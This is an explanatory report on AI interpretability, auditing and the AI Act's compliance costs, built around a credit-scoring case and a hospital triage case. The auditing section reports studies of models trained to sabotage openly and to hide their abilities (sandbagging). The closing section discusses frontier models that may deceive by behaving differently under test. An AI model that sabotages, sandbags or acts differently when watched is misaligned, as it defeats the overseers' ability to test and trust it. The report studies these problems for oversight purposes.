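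Together, these games suggest that inspection sometimes helps, but that an auditor should first try many varied prompts. To use even the best tools from *AuditBench*, the hospital in Case B would have to ask its vendor for control over the text the model receives and continues.

Auditors do better when the model isn't hiding anything. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person and an automated agent examined five models. They identified all three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly, and raised no false alarm about the other two. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some models concealed their abilities, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two once they could also retrain the models.

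Case B's vendor could use the same idea to test its own inspectors. It might train a copy of its model to treat every message about one drug as routine, then give that copy to the inspection team along with several normal copies. If the team can't find the planted fault, its clean report on the real model is weak evidence that the model has no faults.

### Whether finding a fault helps anyone fix it

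*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study very close to Case B, tested whether knowledge of a model's internals can be used to correct its mistakes. The study used 400 patient messages, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. Doctors wrote half of the messages for the study, and the rest came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

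Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weights model, recognised only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. But a linear probe that read its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous message higher than a random harmless one. Basu and colleagues call this difference a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

The true gap is probably smaller. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught, while the 98.2% is a ranking score. The researchers acknowledge that the software they used to classify the model's answers missed some warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better version of the software raised the model's measured detection rate to 72.9%, which cuts the difference to about 25 points.

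The mix of messages may also have inflated the probe's score. Hazards made up 66% of the messages that doctors wrote but only 6% of the real ones, so a probe that had only learned to tell the two sources apart would have scored about 83%. The probe did better than that, so it probably detected actual signs of danger, but a hospital should want to see its score on real messages alone.

Basu and colleagues then tried to use the internal information to correct the model's mistakes. They also tested Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model. The table shows the best setting for each method and a random comparison for Steerling-8B.

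| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: change hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: change random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: turn up sparse-autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 22 towards its usual state for detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: do the same at layer 23, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

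Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. The last method did best, but it would raise the number of hazards detected only from 65 to 80 out of 144. At a weaker setting, pushing in a random direction worked equally well. These counts cover only the hazardous messages, and a hospital would also need to know how many harmless messages the altered model marked as urgent.

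The sparse autoencoder's failure is weaker evidence than it appears. Basu and colleagues trained their own on only 400 messages, and about 1,455 of its features were active at once, far more than the few the method aims for. They acknowledge that a better autoencoder might work.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared such methods on a larger scale, using Google's Gemma-2 models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that in AxBench, a simple probe based on the difference between average activations was best at detecting concepts. Prompting steered models towards a concept better than every method that altered the activations. Orgad and colleagues add that fine-tuning (training the model a little further) often beat those methods too. Steering is only one use of sparse autoencoders, so poor steering results don't count against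 using them to find concepts.

In other cases too, errors could be detected but not corrected. For example, probes could detect hallucinations, but adjusting the model's activations did not correct them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cites similar gaps between detection and correction in mathematics, as well as earlier work by Hase and colleagues showing that finding where a model stores a fact does not predict whether an edit will succeed. Basu and colleagues suggest that a change made while the model runs may fail because later layers compensate for it.

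Repairs through training may be more promising. Orgad and colleagues describe methods that estimate how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour. Researchers have used them to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In robot learning, another group removed harmful demonstrations and matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original data. Case B's vendor could use such methods to look for training messages that taught its model to ignore breathlessness.

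If the vendor has a good probe but no way to repair the model's errors, it can use the probe as an alarm, as Basu and colleagues suggest, and send a nurse any message that the model labels "routine" but the probe flags. It should also try rewriting the model's instructions, which takes less work than altering activations. After any of these changes, the hospital would have to repeat its 29,956-message test.

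### Proposed standards for an audit

Auditors have no agreed standard yet for which of these checks to run. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes eight requirements. Under its approach, experts in the field where the model will be used define what counts as safe. Technical auditors then find and validate the relevant circuits. They translate their findings into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Finally, they verify that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

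In Case B, clinicians might require that the model never label new chest pain as routine. The auditors would then have to find the circuits that handle chest pain, explain them to the clinicians, and say what share of chest-pain messages the explanation accounts for.

According to the paper, current methods fail to meet two critical requirements, which are finding circuits automatically at scale and translating them faithfully into an expert's concepts with measured coverage. Recent tools partly automate labelling and describing circuits, but labels alone don't measure coverage. Circuit tracing comes closest to meeting the validation requirement, though so far mostly for short prompts. Probes have measurable error rates but don't identify a circuit. The triage results suggest that the methods tested there can't make lasting corrections either.

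Barez proposes judging the translation by giving experts predictions that contain known errors and counting how many of the errors they catch with the explanation, with another kind of explanation, and with none. The test must also count the correct predictions that the explanation leads them to reject. Unlike a faithfulness score, this would show whether an explanation is useful to a doctor.

The same agenda describes a hypothetical case in which a doctor corrects a model in conversation and software then permanently edits the model's weights. This could save the vendor from fully retraining the model, and Barez proposes checking each edit for side effects. But a hospital that allowed daily edits could never finish testing one version before the next arrived, so it would do better to collect the corrections and release them together.

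Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing findings after publication. They propose a shared platform where people can post failed replications, criticisms and partial results that would not make a paper on their own. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and auditors could trace each claim to its supporting experiments and assumptions. Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard for the minimum information researchers must report about certain genetic experiments.

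According to the guidelines, completing them as a checklist does not prove a study correct, and nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested it in practice. This process would do little to help a regulator that needs a rule next year, but a rule that required today's methods could soon be requiring the wrong ones.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* suggests a narrower step for the largest models. By 2028, a provider's submission to EU authorities could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit in a secure computing environment. The certificate would give measures of how well a probe detects a condition and how much the model's behaviour changes when auditors disable the part they have identified. It would also include a code identifying the environment where the audit ran.

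Those figures would be useful, but an auditor could get good ones from a single choice of settings. The certificate should therefore also include the largest share of defensible settings that led to the same finding, and how often the audit team found faults planted in a similar model.

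## What inspection costs providers, users and maintainers

The costs of audits like these recur as the model changes. The provider, which has the weights, pays much of the cost at first but can pass it on in its prices. The deployer has to find staff to act on the results. Researchers have measured the extra computing closely, but there are far fewer figures for staff time, even though it is the largest cost in both Case A and Case B.

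### The items and who pays them

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* for the European Commission when it was proposing the AI Act. The table uses two of the study's estimates of the cost of the paperwork.

| Item | Who pays first | Best available figure |
|---|---|---|
| Building the method | Provider, or a deployer that runs its own model | Ranges from a few hundred labelled examples for a probe to petabytes of storage for a full toolkit |
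| Extra computing per decision | Whoever runs the model | About 1% for a production probe |
| Staff time per explanation | Deployer | No general figure |
| Rebuilding and retesting after an update | Provider rebuilds, deployer retests | No general figure |
| Records | Provider and deployer | €4,390 per system a year (Renda and colleagues) |
| Training for oversight | Deployer | 8 hours per system a year (Renda and colleagues) |
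| Exposure of secrets or weaknesses | Mostly the provider | No figure |

Most of the €4,390 for records pays for 5% of a data officer's time. Storage costs little if the deployer is selective about what to keep. In Case A, 40 Shapley values for each of 500,000 applications come to 20 million numbers, or about 160 megabytes a year. In Case B, suppose the model has 40 layers with 4,000 activations each, and an average message is 200 tokens long. Keeping every activation for a million messages would take about 64 terabytes, and the hospital would have to protect all of it as patient data. Keeping only the probe's scores would take a few megabytes.

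Companies told the Commission that records could reveal details of their systems and code to competitors or attackers. A provider can roughly estimate the cost of this risk by multiplying the chance of a leak by the loss it would cause. If it expects one leak in 500 years of inspections, and a leak would cost €10 million, the expected cost is €20,000 a year. Nobody has good data for either number, so a provider that wants to avoid inspection can easily make the risk look large.

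### What a full toolkit takes

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released a free set of sparse autoencoders, transcoders and related tools for Gemma 3, its family of open-weights models. According to the announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have about 44 billion parameters in total. The tools have more than 11 times as many parameters as the models they describe, even when the base and chat versions of each size are counted separately.

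The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains why the tools are so large. The researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes at three places in every layer. Tools that span several layers are even larger, because they need weights for every pair of layers. Covering twice as many layers doubles the input data and roughly quadruples the number of weights. The researchers skipped calculations for inactive features, which kept the growth in computing closer to double. They trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of tool Anthropic used for circuit tracing, only for the two smallest models.

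Neither document gives the total amount of computing used. The nearest published figure is for the first version of the toolkit, which covered the older Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that producing its more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million features in total, took over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of storage. The second version needed almost five times as much storage, 110 petabytes. At an assumed €20 per terabyte per month, that would cost €2.2 million a month, though a developer can delete the stored activations after training the tools.

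Few deployers need anything like this. If Case B's hospital wants to know only whether the model registers breathlessness, the vendor can train one probe on one layer. When a toolkit is public, one company pays for it and everyone else can use it. A hospital that ran Gemma 3 on its own computers could start with Google DeepMind's tools for free. Case B's vendor has a closed model, so it would have to build its own tools.

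### Why an update breaks the tools

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. Training a new version can change which activations carry a piece of information, even if the new model handles that information just as well.

The small probe described earlier had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A message about breathlessness with activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8 scored 0.82, above the threshold of 0.7. Suppose the new version of the model swaps the roles of the first two activations, so the same message now produces 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8. The old probe gives a sum of −1.2 and a score of 0.23, so it raises no alarm. A probe retrained on the new model would have weights of −1, 2 and 0.5 and would score the message at 0.82 again.

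The old probe still produces a number for every message, so its failure isn't obvious. The vendor may notice that alarms have become much rarer, but a change in patients' messages would look the same. To find the cause, the vendor can run a fixed set of labelled messages through the new model. If the probe used to catch 90 of the set's 100 messages about breathlessness and now catches 60, the cause must be the new model, because the messages are the same.

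Engineers can measure how much of the variation in the new model's activations a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They can also replace the real activations with the reconstructed ones and measure how much worse the model predicts text. McDougall and colleagues use both measures but say the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. A good result doesn't guarantee that the features still mean the same thing. A feature named "breathing difficulty" might now respond to any mention of exercise, so someone has to retest the important names.

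Some of the work of training autoencoders can be reused for a related model. To make autoencoders for Gemma 3's chat models, McDougall and colleagues took the ones for the base models and trained them a little further on conversations. This was faster than starting afresh and made the two sets easy to compare. They cite earlier DeepMind work in which most features remained after the same step. But a chat model is a further-trained copy of its base model, whereas Gemma 3 was a new generation. For its base models, they started the single-layer autoencoders from random values, although they already had a full set for Gemma 2.

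Case B's vendor may therefore be able to adapt its tools if the twice-yearly replacement is a retrained copy of the old model, but it should expect to rebuild them if it is a new design. The clinicians' labelled messages remain useful in either case because they describe the patients, not the model. The hospital should make sure its contract lets it keep the messages.

Case A has the same problem in a simpler form. The Shapley values in the earlier example divided the difference between an applicant's approval probability of 0.20 and the average of 0.70. If a new model gives the same applicant 0.20 but its average is 0.60, the difference to divide falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the order of the reasons may change. The lender has to recalculate the average for each new model. It also has to keep the old model and its comparison data to answer an applicant who disputes last year's refusal. Companies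 that frequently release new versions objected to a similar demand when the Commission consulted them, because they would have to keep every version available.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people can't keep up with such changes by hand, since a system has often changed again by the time they finish assessing it. They propose software that would check a system against the law after every change and repair what it can. The software would depend on accurate, current information from every supplier, and they acknowledge that verifying this information without direct access is an open problem.

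### Measuring explainability debt

Explanations can also get worse without any update to the model if the cases it handles change. In *TRACE*, Pathak (October 2026) proposed measuring this as "explainability debt", the share of a system's decisions that its owner can't currently explain to an agreed standard.

Each week, software explains a sample of 500 decisions and scores each explanation:

Q = 0.5 × EC + 0.3 × CMC + 0.2 × TS

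EC measures how much of the prediction the eight most important inputs account for. CMC measures how closely two explanation methods agree on the ranking of the inputs. TS measures how similar the explanations for similar decisions are from one week to the next. If the three are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90, the combined score, Q, is 0.79. That meets the general standard of 0.75, but not the standard of 0.90 for transactions above $10,000. The debt score is the share of sampled decisions that fall short of the standard that applies to them.

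Pathak tested the method for twelve months on one system, a neural network that checks 50,000 payments a day for fraud. The debt score rose from 0.11 in the first week to 0.23 in week 52, when auditors arrived, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 98%. Pathak attributes two-thirds of the rise to a change in how often customers made payments. If so, a team that watched only accuracy would have missed that change.

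Some of the paper's other results conflict with its own figures. Pathak reports that the debt was growing by 0.008 a week and that the method predicted six months ahead that the debt would pass the limit of 0.25. But a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is only about 0.0024 a week, and 0.23 is below the limit. Pathak also attributes 0.18 of the final 0.23 to payments above $10,000, which made up 12% of the volume and so could have contributed at most 0.12 to a true share of all decisions. The sample deliberately overrepresented large payments, so the score probably overstates the debt across the whole system.

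The score also doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful, since two methods can consistently agree on the wrong reason. Monitoring explanations separately from accuracy is still useful, and Case A's lender could do it with a more direct test of faithfulness. Each week it could rerun a sample of refusals, changing the input cited as the main reason, and count how often the approval probability hardly moves. If that count rises, the notices are getting worse.

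### A yearly budget for each case

The recurring items fit into one formula:

C = F/L + U(M + V) + N × c + E × t × w

C is the yearly cost of interpretability, and the table defines the other terms. The number of decisions and Case B's two updates a year come from the case descriptions. The other values are assumptions, which an organisation should replace with its own.

| Term | Meaning | Case A | Case B |
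|---|---|---|---|
| F | Set-up, including staff training | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| L | Years the set-up lasts | 4 | 3 |
| U | Model updates a year | 1 | 2 |
| M | Rebuilding the tools after an update | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| V | Retesting the tools after an update | €15,000 | €5,000 |
| N | Decisions a year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| c | Extra computing and storage per decision | €0.001 | €0.00002 |
| E | Cases a year in which a person gives or checks an explanation | 4,000 | 20,000 |
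| t | Hours per case | 0.5 | 1/30 |
| w | Hourly cost of staff | €50 | €50 |

In Case A, software generates a notice for each of the 200,000 refusals, and staff spend half an hour on each of the 2% that applicants dispute. In Case B, the vendor runs a probe for signs of danger, and a nurse spends two minutes on each of the 2% of all messages that the probe flags but the model labelled routine. If the model costs the vendor €0.002 per message to run, a 1% overhead adds €0.00002 per message.

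| Yearly cost | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, F/L | €30,000 | €20,000 |
| Updates, U(M + V) | €25,000 | €20,000 |
| Computing, N × c | €500 | €20 |
| Staff time, E × t × w | €100,000 | €33,333 |
| Total | €155,500 | €73,353 |
| Per decision | 31 cents | 7 cents |

Staff time is the largest cost in both cases, at 64% of the total in Case A and 45% in Case B. Computing has little effect on either total. If it cost ten times as much, Case A's total would rise by 3% and Case B's by €180.

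The lender pays the full cost. In Case B, the vendor pays about €30,000 a year for set-up, rebuilding and computing, and will probably try to recover it through its price. The hospital pays about €43,000 for nurses' and clinicians' time.

Case B's result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the probe flagged 5.5% of messages instead of 2%, staff time would rise to about €92,000. If the vendor updated its model every month, upkeep would rise to €120,000 and become the largest item. A hospital that wants inspection should therefore negotiate both access to the model and how often it changes.

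The budget leaves out the 1,000 hours of clinicians' time needed to test each new version of the model, because a closed model needs that test too. But if inspection leads the vendor to repair the model between updates, the hospital must repeat the test, at a cost of €50,000. Circuit tracing would also add about €600 for each mislabelled message it explained, given the hours and success rate above.

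A scorecard would save the lender in Case A much of the €55,000 it spends on set-up and updates, but not the time it spends on disputes. If the scorecard led to 300 more defaults a year, as in the earlier example, the saving would disappear once the average default cost more than €183.

### What it costs to stay closed

A closed model avoids most of these costs but creates others that organisations rarely budget for. Good published figures for these are lacking, so the amounts here again rest on assumptions.

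Disputes take longer when nobody can say why the model refused someone. The explanation tools in Case A cost €55,500 a year, excluding staff time spent on disputes. With 4,000 disputes and staff time at €50 an hour, the tools pay for themselves if they shorten the average dispute by 17 minutes.

Finding a fault takes longer too. Pathak describes auditors asking why the fraud system had denied one transaction. The team had explanation software but couldn't give an answer that met the required standard, and months of investigation followed. With a fully closed model, an investigator can only change the inputs and watch the outputs, or wait for the vendor.

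An incident that nobody can explain may force a deployer to stop using the model, because the deployer can't tell whether the fault will recur. During such a stoppage, if Case B's nurses had to sort every message by hand at two minutes each, the work would take about 640 hours a week and cost €32,000. The year's inspection budget would pay for itself if inspection shortened stoppages by a total of 2.3 weeks, but it may not, because inspection often fails to find the cause. The hospital should count only part of the projected saving until it has seen the vendor's inspectors find a planted fault.

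If the model stays closed, the hospital also depends on its vendor for any account of what went wrong. Inspection doesn't entirely solve this, because a probe built for one vendor's model doesn't work on another's. A hospital that has paid for such tools may even find it harder to switch vendors.

### What the AI Act adds

Interpretability is only part of the cost of complying with the AI Act, and published estimates don't separate it from the rest. Renda and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of five groups of requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000:

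| Requirement | Cost per system a year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users and others | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The estimated cost of meeting the requirements is about 17% of the system's value. The researchers listed the tasks under each requirement, estimated how many minutes each would take, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. They added the cost of data, security tests and part of a specialist's salary. Most experts at a workshop thought the wage was too low for AI specialists. If every wage doubled, the total would be about €53,000.

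Information and oversight, the two items closest to interpretability, cost €11,391 in total, but much of that pays for instructions, answering questions and general supervision. The researchers allowed 95 minutes, or about €51, for describing what a model optimises for and how it weighs its parameters. They noted that some providers might have to redesign a system to make it explainable, but they did not estimate the cost of doing so, which could be the largest interpretability cost.

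A 2021 paper by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives a much larger figure of up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS, the research institute that led the study by Renda and colleagues, disputes this figure. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) suggests that the think tank added together two of the study's figures: €330,000, the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system and assessing one product, and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A quality management system is a company's written procedures for building and checking its products, so we can learn almost nothing from the total about the cost of understanding a model.

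The addition itself is sound, because Renda and colleagues give nearly the same total. They estimate that the first year costs €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no quality system. Those numbers came largely from one expert at the electronics company Philips, and six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey found them the most realistic. For a firm that already has a quality system, the one-off cost falls to between €117,750 and €174,800.

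*The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), published by the think tank ITIF, reports both sides of the dispute. Its author, Ben Mueller, defended counting the cost of the quality system because it is expensive to set up. Commission staff called that misleading, since most companies that make AI systems already have one. The figure is therefore a fair upper estimate for a new firm entering a regulated market, but a poor guide to what the average provider will pay. Marino and Lane still cited the figure in 2026.

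CEPS also objects to the think tank's estimate that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The think tank seems to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, whereas CEPS assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. Renda and colleagues' projections for high-risk systems, which allow for what companies already do, total about €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025.

The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that its changes to digital rules will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This figure covers the whole package, which changes the rules on data, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents as well as AI. The estimate also dates from the proposals of November 2025, before the AI amendments became law.

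Companies that already follow strict rules should have less new work to do. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups about the AI Act. The online bank N26 told them that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules. N26 saw the overlap as a source of duplicate paperwork, but it also means that Case A's lender may already have much of the evidence. Tiplu, a medical software company, said it could probably manage separate assessments under the medical device rules and the AI Act, but that smaller companies would find them extremely burdensome.

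### How the burden falls on small firms

Many of these costs are the same for a small firm as for a large one. Renda and colleagues treated about half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system, and all of its yearly upkeep, as fixed. The table applies their formula to a provider that starts without a quality system and brings one product to market. The first row extends the formula to a firm with ten employees.

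| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400 to €401,450 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

Opponents of the rules cite higher costs. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues that the Act is backfiring, puts the cost for a firm with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

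Small firms also lose time. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that each development cycle now included an extra round of compliance and legal review. Large companies have departments for this work, and some can turn compliance into a competitive advantage. Some interviewees told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid regulated uses altogether. The proposed amendments offer limited help. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) says they would extend some of the relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger.

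Small deployers have a similar problem with inspection itself, which costs them more per message. In Case B, set-up and updates cost €40,000 a year, or 4 cents for each of the hospital group's million messages. A clinic that receives 20,000 messages a year would pay €2 a message. If 50 such clinics used the same model and shared one probe, the cost would fall to 4 cents a message, but each clinic would still need to check that the probe worked on its own patients' messages.

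## Deciding how much opacity to accept

Whether an interpretability requirement is worth its drawbacks depends on what could go wrong if nobody understands the model, and on what else would catch the problem. People willing to accept opaque models point out that society already relies on medicines and experts that nobody can fully explain. Their critics think a model differs from both in ways that matter to the people it affects.

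### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still can't say for certain why lithium stabilises mood. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) takes these examples from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. A less accurate model misses more illness, so London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". The public may agree. In a study it cites of two citizens' juries, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

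A persuasive explanation can do harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong.

The comparison with drugs is limited, though, because a pill has the same contents years after its trial, while Case B's vendor replaces its model twice a year. A hospital that wants to treat the model like a drug has to repeat the trial after each replacement.

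Hatherley and colleagues accept that the drug examples are a powerful argument against banning opaque systems, but they still argue for preferring interpretable ones. An accurate tool helps patients only if clinicians act on it sensibly, and experts often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, especially if they find it opaque. Suppose doctors working alone would miss 100 cancers. If an opaque tool flags 90 of them and doctors act on 70% of its flags, they catch 63. With an interpretable tool that flags only 80, they catch 72 if they act on 90% of its flags.

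It is less clear whether readability raises that share. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see how the model worked did not follow its predictions any more closely. A hospital can find out by giving both tools to its clinicians and counting how often they overrule each one and how often they are right to do so. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if the clinicians' preference is a prejudice, designers have reason to respect it, because a tool can't help if doctors refuse to use it.

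A well-known model for predicting pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the people who most needed treatment.

Defenders of closed models are right that the model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. But testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those records reflect the same intensive care for asthma patients. Somebody had to notice the odd role of asthma in the model, which is easier when people can read the model.

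### Whether machines face a double standard

Human decisions are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that people are often wrong about why they decided something and invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues worry that regulators hold machines to a standard that no judge or loan officer could meet. They think a machine's decisions should be explained the way people explain their own to each other, in terms of aims and beliefs rather than internal parts.

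The public may overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In a study described by Emma Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but objects that the hidden part of human thinking is familiar. It evolved slowly, works much the same way in everyone, and rarely produces a bizarre decision. AI systems come from different data, have different goals and change quickly, so their hidden parts could produce kinds of error or prejudice that nobody has learned to expect.

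Hill's argument is stronger for some systems than for others. Case A's model can only produce a score from 40 known inputs, and it gives the same applicant the same score every time, which a tired loan officer may not. A general-purpose language model that can write programs and send messages can behave unexpectedly in many more ways.

The argument of Zerilli and colleagues also depends on who needs the explanation. Everyday reasons suit a refused applicant, but an engineer who must repair the model needs more, just as an accident investigator needs more than an account of what the aircraft was meant to do.

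### Scale and the right to contest

A model repeats its errors in every case it handles. Case A's lender uses its model to decide 500,000 applications a year, which would take 250 loan officers deciding 2,000 each. An officer who distrusts people from one postcode harms at most 2,000 applicants a year, and some of them might succeed with a colleague. A model with the same fault applies it to all 500,000 applications, and an applicant who tries again gets the same answer. When several lenders buy the same model, going to a competitor doesn't help either.

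The repetition also makes the fault easier to find and correct. Auditors can run thousands of invented applications through one model in an afternoon, which they could not do with 250 people, and correcting the model fixes every later decision. Hill quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who compare compulsory software upgrades to professionals' mandatory continuing education. Scale is therefore a reason to test a model more thoroughly than a person and to limit how long a fault can continue before someone checks for it. It justifies examining the model's internals only if testing would miss the fault.

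People also need to know the grounds for a decision to contest it, but a lender can state those grounds without tracing the whole model, as the notice in Case A showed. Besides a true reason, the applicant needs staff who have the authority to overrule the model on appeal. Without them, even a detailed explanation is of little use.

### Authorising a use instead of opening a model

Even people who accept opaque models usually set conditions. In 2019 the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm suggested that black boxes are useful when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, when they give the best results available, or when they give researchers ideas to investigate. An online shop's recommendations easily meet the first condition. Hospital triage might meet the second but not the first, so a deployer also has to decide which condition matters most.

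Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, offer a fuller set of conditions. They agree that evidence about a model's internals is valuable, but call it the "open-box fallacy" to demand that this evidence decide whether anyone may use the model. A hospital relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a surgeon's licence, and lets the surgeon operate without a theory of the surgeon's brain. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements for each use of an AI model, because a model that does one task well may fail at a similar one.

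The paper proposes a measure called Verification Coverage, which has six components. The table shows the proposed measurement for each component and the paper's grades for existing US rules on medical AI and credit. These grades don't assess the models themselves.

| Component | Proposed measure | Medicine | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Share of real queries that fall within the approved use | High | High |
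| Verifier strength | Whether someone or something can check each output | High | Medium |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for watching performance after release | Low | Low |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the deployment | High | High |
| Contestability | A documented route of appeal, with response times and results | Medium | High |
| Revocation readiness | Set triggers for withdrawal, a named decision-maker and a measured time to act | Medium | Medium |

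For an actual deployment, each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

The proposal uses the lowest score because an average would hide gaps. If a hospital meets every requirement except having a way to withdraw the system, the average is 5/6, or 0.83, but the lowest score is 0. Under the proposal, nobody may then use the system until the hospital has fixed that gap. A score of 1 only allows the responsible institution to consider the system, and does not oblige it to approve it.

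Applied literally, the rule could stop the use of most AI medical devices on the US market, because Konrad and colleagues say a missing plan would block authorisation, and published FDA summaries mention a prospective surveillance study for only 9% of the AI devices reviewed. The rule also depends on who decides what counts as "well documented". A company could claim a 1 by writing an appeals procedure that nobody uses, so Konrad and colleagues ask for response times and outcomes as well as the procedure.

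Proponents of the measure reply to several objections. In fields where nobody can check the outputs, they think the system should only advise a named person, not act alone. If anyone can download a model, they place the duty on whoever builds it into a working system. They also deny that the measure only repackages existing law, since rules such as New York City's on hiring software require a bias audit but give rejected candidates no meaningful way to appeal.

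Their reply on deception is weaker. They concede that inspection is probably the most direct way to detect a model's hidden aims, and that it is necessary where it provides the only reliable signal. They cite the 53-point gap in the patient-message study as evidence that understanding a model doesn't bring control over it, but that figure probably overstates the difference. A deployer could also respond to a detected fault by withdrawing the model instead of repairing it.

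### Frontier models

The possibility of deception matters most for the most capable models, because tests alone cannot clear a model that behaves differently when tested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

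Amodei thought AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He expected that interpretability would dependably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but feared this would be too late. Anthropic aimed to use it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since he said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a competitive advantage.

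Yet he opposed making companies inspect their models, "at least at this stage", because nobody could say what such a law should require. He wanted them to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they used interpretability before release. He also supported export controls on chips, partly to gain time for interpretability research.

Others doubted that the research would succeed even with more time. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are too complex to explain by taking them apart piece by piece. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* acknowledges this scepticism but still recommends more public funding for the work, alongside strong evaluations and control measures. It also suggests that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for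 high-stakes uses. They could do this by counting the risk of an opaque system as part of its price, though the memo notes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult.

By June 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". In *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, Turan (2026) quotes him as wanting frontier models to undergo technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, with the power to block or reverse a release.

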